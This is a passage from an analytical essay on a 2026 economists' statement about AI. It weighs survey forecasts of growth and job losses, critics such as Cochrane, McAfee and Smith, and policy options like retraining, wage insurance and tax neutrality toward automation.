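On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14 percent. Every group also forecast growth, first using its own expectations about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives the median forecasts for yearly growth in American GDP, except those that assumed slow or moderate progress.

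| Group | 2025–29, own expectations | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, own expectations | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

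The median economist thinks that even if AI became better than people at most tasks, growth would rise only to a rate the United States last sustained in the decade to 2001. That is hard to reconcile with a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. But the economists were far from sure, and their typical range for growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, ran from 1 to 7 percent.

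The economists forecast modest growth but still expected AI to eliminate jobs. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises economists' written explanations for why they expected so little growth from such powerful AI. Some pointed to shortages of energy and chips. Others noted that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Korinek uses much the same history to stress how unusual AI may be, while these economists use it to predict what AI will do. The history alone can't settle which view is right, because the causes of the earlier delays may not apply to AI.

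Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they differed on how soon it would arrive. They contrast this with the 2025 argument by Cunningham, probably the Tom Cunningham who helped organise the statement, that the main dispute is over the pace of AI itself. If Karger and colleagues are right, much of the disagreement would remain even after the release of a much more capable model. Evidence that firms were reorganising around AI would do more to resolve it.

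The economists' medians have two weaknesses. Only two of the 69 participants came from the survey's category of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, and the participants were younger and less cited than the people invited. Weighting for experience and region changed the results little, but it can't show what the missing laureates would have said. The probabilities for AI progress are also out of date. On METR's tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeded about half the time on tasks that take human experts about 12 hours. METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs, and the scenarios also cover robots, but for programming, a 39 percent chance that AI gets no further than the slow scenario by 2030 now looks much too high.

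### Forecasts that are moving

The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to a separate panel every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 by AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

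The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are much more than "a few years" away, but the experts also gave a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier, on the same assumption. Multiplying the two probabilities gives very roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039.

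The definition is also much stricter than anything the statement requires. AI that transformed accountancy, law and programming would not meet it if it fell short in one other office occupation. A system that did meet it, however, would not transform anything within days. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, while Korinek was talking about how long people have to adjust.

Another question on the same survey comes closer to the signatories' claim. Experts estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale places electricity at level 8, as a technology of the century, agriculture at level 9, as a technology of the millennium, and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 8 the highest probability, 35 percent. They gave level 9 a probability of 24 percent and level 10 a probability of 11 percent.

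An effect larger than the Industrial Revolution's would presumably belong at level 9 or above, so these experts gave an effect of roughly that size about a one-in-three chance within 14 years. But the scale measures importance to society in general, and the experts did not have to estimate how much output or employment would change.

The panel's forecasts have moved towards the signatories' view. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The panel may still be underestimating the pace. Its median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

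The panel's survey two rounds later closed six days before the statement came out. The median expert expected rapid AI progress to bring growth of 5 percent a year in advanced economies by 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. These figures are well above the 3.5 percent that economists gave for the United States, perhaps because this panel includes many people who work on AI.

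The economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at one in seven. That is high enough to justify signing such a conditional statement, but much too low to mean that they expect "only a few years" to adapt.

### The steam engine nobody steered

Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was the statement's harshest critic. Axios quoted a post on X in which he said he was glad that no "self-appointed 'policy maker'" had steered the development of the steam engine. He added that the people who steered nuclear power "destroyed it".

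Governments did interfere with steam. In 1775 Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, and some economists blame the patent for holding back better engines. That example supports Cochrane's argument, but the history of American steamboats fits it less well. Congress waited for harm to appear before acting, as Cochrane recommends. Boilers exploded so often that it passed a safety law in 1838, but the law was weak. Congress didn't pass a stricter one until 1852, and passengers kept dying until well after that.

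Cochrane set out his case at more length on a Cato Institute podcast with the economist Ryan Bourne. He hopes AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age, as the internet was in the 1990s and the steam engine in the 1830s, but he expects productivity to rise slowly. If AI harms employment, he thinks governments can react "in real time". He also asked for what economists normally demand before they support regulation, which is evidence of a market failure and an explanation of how the regulation would fix it. In his view, nobody had provided either.

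His evidence that workers will cope is that scribes, wagon drivers and farmers all lost work to machines, and they or their children found other work. The farmers are a poor precedent for a society with five years to adapt, because the move out of agriculture took decades. About 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 (Cochrane's figure of 70 percent is too high), and the share didn't fall below 5 percent until about 1970. Much of the adjustment came from farmers' children taking other jobs.

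Cochrane's better argument is that laws protecting existing jobs are a poor remedy because they make employers reluctant to hire, which hurts displaced workers most. If AI did eliminate jobs quickly, workers would probably find new ones sooner in a country where firms hire freely. But that is a reason to review labour law before the job losses begin.

McAfee called the signatories' approach "upstream governance", meaning that they want to build rules and institutions before anybody knows what AI's effects will be. He argued that the effects might be mild, that existing institutions might handle them, or that the new interventions might be bad ones. He recalled the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and wondered how many of its signatories still thought the pause would have been a good idea. The letter shows how an alarm can look overdone three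 years later, but since no pause took place, it isn't evidence that acting on the alarm would have done harm.

Korinek warned in the press release against waiting for certainty. McAfee and Cochrane want to see effects before acting, but they don't ask for certainty. So the disagreement is over how much damage would occur between the first clear evidence and a working response. One reader of McAfee's post objected that Congress still hadn't dealt with social media's harms to children after well over a decade.

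Trade Adjustment Assistance, an existing American programme, suggests how both sides could get much of what they want. Congress created it in 1962, and it paid for training and income support for people who lost their jobs to imports. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which found that it shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. The programme paid for itself once its effects on taxes and benefits were counted.

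The programme existed before most of the job losses and paid out only after people had lost their jobs, so nobody had to predict which industries would shrink or improvise a response. Congress let it close to new applicants in 2022. A similar scheme for AI would fit McAfee's rewritten last point almost exactly, but it might not work as well if many occupations shrank at once, because retrained workers need somebody to hire them.

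### Watching more closely

Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data was one of his highest priorities, as Platformer reported. He had said at the launch of the Canaries Dashboard that "we are flying blind into one of the most consequential periods in world history" (quoted by Lichtenberg).

Cochrane said on the Cato Institute podcast that economists were already publishing many papers on AI, that the Stanford laboratory behind the statement did little else, and that the call to "understand" AI sounded like a request for subsidies. The political scientist Dave Karpf also described the statement as "a request for research funding" rather than a call to arms.

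They are right that there is no shortage of papers, but good data are scarce. The best evidence on young workers comes from payroll records that one private company, ADP, chose to share, and the evidence on what people use AI for comes largely from the companies that sell it. Researchers can't buy a good national survey of how firms use AI if nobody has run one. Since everyone benefits from published statistics whether or not they paid for them, private companies will tend to produce too few, which is the sort of market failure Cochrane was asking about.

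He also needs the figures more than most people do, because his proposal to respond when the effects appear depends on being able to see them.

Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab followed up on this part of the statement in August 2026 by releasing the first of its AI Economic Indicators. The indicators are measurements and don't include policy recommendations for governments.

### Who steers, and towards what

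Economists objected to the word "steer" more than to anything else in the statement. Henderson, in *This is something*, agreed with the first two points, including the "vastly shorter time frame", but thought the word "sounds an awful lot like government control". He was disappointed that Tyler Cowen had signed and more disappointed that Alex Tabarrok had, because he considers Tabarrok the stronger supporter of free markets.

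Henderson's reading is reasonable, because the signatories asked for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", and companies alone probably couldn't provide all of those. But the signatories addressed technology leaders and economists as well as policymakers, and a company can steer AI without the government's help by building a tool that helps nurses instead of one that replaces them.

Cochrane asked who would decide what "benefits society". He feared that a political movement would capture any agency with that power. He added that if companies had to submit models for approval, officials would start by checking what chatbots said about sensitive political subjects. Bourne worried that a policy favouring tools for workers over automation could give up some of the growth that makes AI worth having, because much of the gain from new technology has come from replacing human labour.

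Acemoglu has said that the organisers approached him with an earlier version of the statement, which he felt unable to sign, and that he helped revise it. He wrote that he agreed wholeheartedly with the ending. In the part of his post that Axios quoted, he argued that good AI has to complement people, and he sees the industry's pursuit of human-level AI as a thinly disguised plan for "displacing humans from meaningful work".

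Smith suspects that the phrase about steering was Acemoglu's condition for signing. That is plausible, because Acemoglu had argued for redirecting technology long before the statement, but it is unproven, because he hasn't said which words he changed. Either way, his signature is mainly support for changing AI's direction.

Smith's main objection is that nobody knows how to steer invention in workers' favor. James Watt, working on his engine in the 1760s, could not have foreseen most of the uses of steam, let alone whether they would create more jobs than they destroyed. AI researchers have done no better at predicting what would happen to radiologists. Smith therefore expects that any expert panel that tried to encourage worker-friendly inventions and discourage the rest would choose which to reward more or less at random.

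This is a powerful argument against choosing between research projects, and Acemoglu has not given a convincing answer to it. It is much weaker against policies that change what employers pay for. Karger and colleagues cite Abbott and Bogenschneider, who argue that existing tax systems favour automation because firms can deduct the cost of machines while governments tax labour. Suppose a clerk and a software system cost the same before tax, and the tax system makes the clerk 20 percent more expensive. The firm will choose the software even if the clerk is slightly better at the job. A government could remove that bias without knowing anything about next year's inventions. Because the government's own tax rules created the bias, removing it ought to appeal to Cochrane.

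*Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), based on an August interview, reports that Acemoglu wants governments to support AI tools that make workers more effective, reconsider how they tax capital gains and wages, limit the dominance of the largest technology companies, give workers more say and strengthen the safety net. Of these policies, only the support for particular tools requires the foresight that Smith thinks nobody has.

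Acemoglu called himself "very worried that things won't work out if we don't change things now". In the same interview he said there was little evidence of wide AI adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service had barely moved. He seems to consider the matter urgent because he expects the direction of AI development to become harder to change, not because of any effect already under way.

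### The policies nobody named

Smith had a more practical reason for refusing. He expected that if the organisers later published specific policies, people would associate him with them even if he had signed only the first text, so by signing he would in effect endorse proposals he had not seen. He said he would consider signing a version with specifics, though he also suggested that the best economic response might be to do nothing for now.

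The surveys support his caution, because economists who agree that something should be done don't agree on what. Karger and colleagues asked about six policies, and support among economists ranged from 71.8 percent for retraining to 13.7 percent for a job guarantee, with 37.4 percent supporting a universal basic income. Among the public, 57.1 percent supported a job guarantee. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that 45.9 percent of economists opposed a tax on computing power, the policy on the list that comes closest to steering AI.

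Economists expected even the favourite policy, retraining, to have little effect. If AI progress were rapid, they thought retraining would raise labour force participation by one percentage point in 2030, or about 2.8 million people. They gave it a 10 percent chance of becoming law.

It is also hard for a government to decide which occupations to retrain people for when it can't tell which ones will shrink. Smith wrote in September that it was "a good bet" that AI would eventually make some occupations obsolete, but that so far it was "extremely hard" to identify any, according to Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026).

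Insurance avoids that problem because it pays whoever loses out. Platformer lists several proposals of this kind from economists and policy researchers outside the group of organisers. Kathryn Anne Edwards wants to overhaul unemployment insurance and help displaced workers pay to move. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution has suggested wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, as well as incentives for employers to hire young people. Cochrane might object to the cost, but none of these proposals would require steering AI.

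### Does the AI industry profit from the warning?

Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a text that describes their products as potentially more important than the steam engine. Karpf thinks this is central to understanding the statement. He argues that the industry depends on "futurity", the shared feeling that certain companies are where the future is happening, and that investors pay for that feeling more than for present profits. The industry therefore needs regular events that make AI seem to be advancing quickly. In his view, the statement is such an event because it has an urgent title and the signatures of 16 Nobel laureates, however little the text contains.

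Karpf is persuasive about how such a letter works in the press, but he gives no evidence that the companies planned it. The statement is also less empty than he claims. Several academic economists disagreed with it, though Karpf asks what academic economist would, and they objected to particular words.

Cochrane suggested two motives. Companies that are losing money want investors to believe that AI will be enormously powerful, and companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centres would welcome regulation that kept out cheaper rivals. The first motive fits the statement well. The second is more speculative, because the signatories proposed no regulation, and a warning about mass unemployment could just as easily lead to taxes on AI companies. McAfee refused to sign partly because he thought AI already had a bad enough reputation with politicians and the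 press.

The survey evidence offers a rough check on whether people close to the industry exaggerate. AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress by 2030 a combined probability of 62 percent, and economists gave it 61 percent. But the AI experts expected rapid progress to produce much more growth, 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s against the economists' 3.5 percent. They were therefore more optimistic than the economists only about AI's economic effects, where they have less expertise. The group of AI experts is small, and only about half of them worked in industry, so this is at most a hint of bias.

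The conflict matters most for Korinek, because the figure of "a few years" is his alone. The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* reports that he joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026, but he was already talking about similarly short timescales in 2025. His views therefore can't have come from being hired, although Anthropic may have hired him because of them, and he may have advised the company before he joined.

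Some economists outside the AI companies also have a financial interest in the argument. Workhelix stands to gain if organisations believe that AI is about to transform them, and its founders include the statement's lead organiser and one of the statement's best-known critics.
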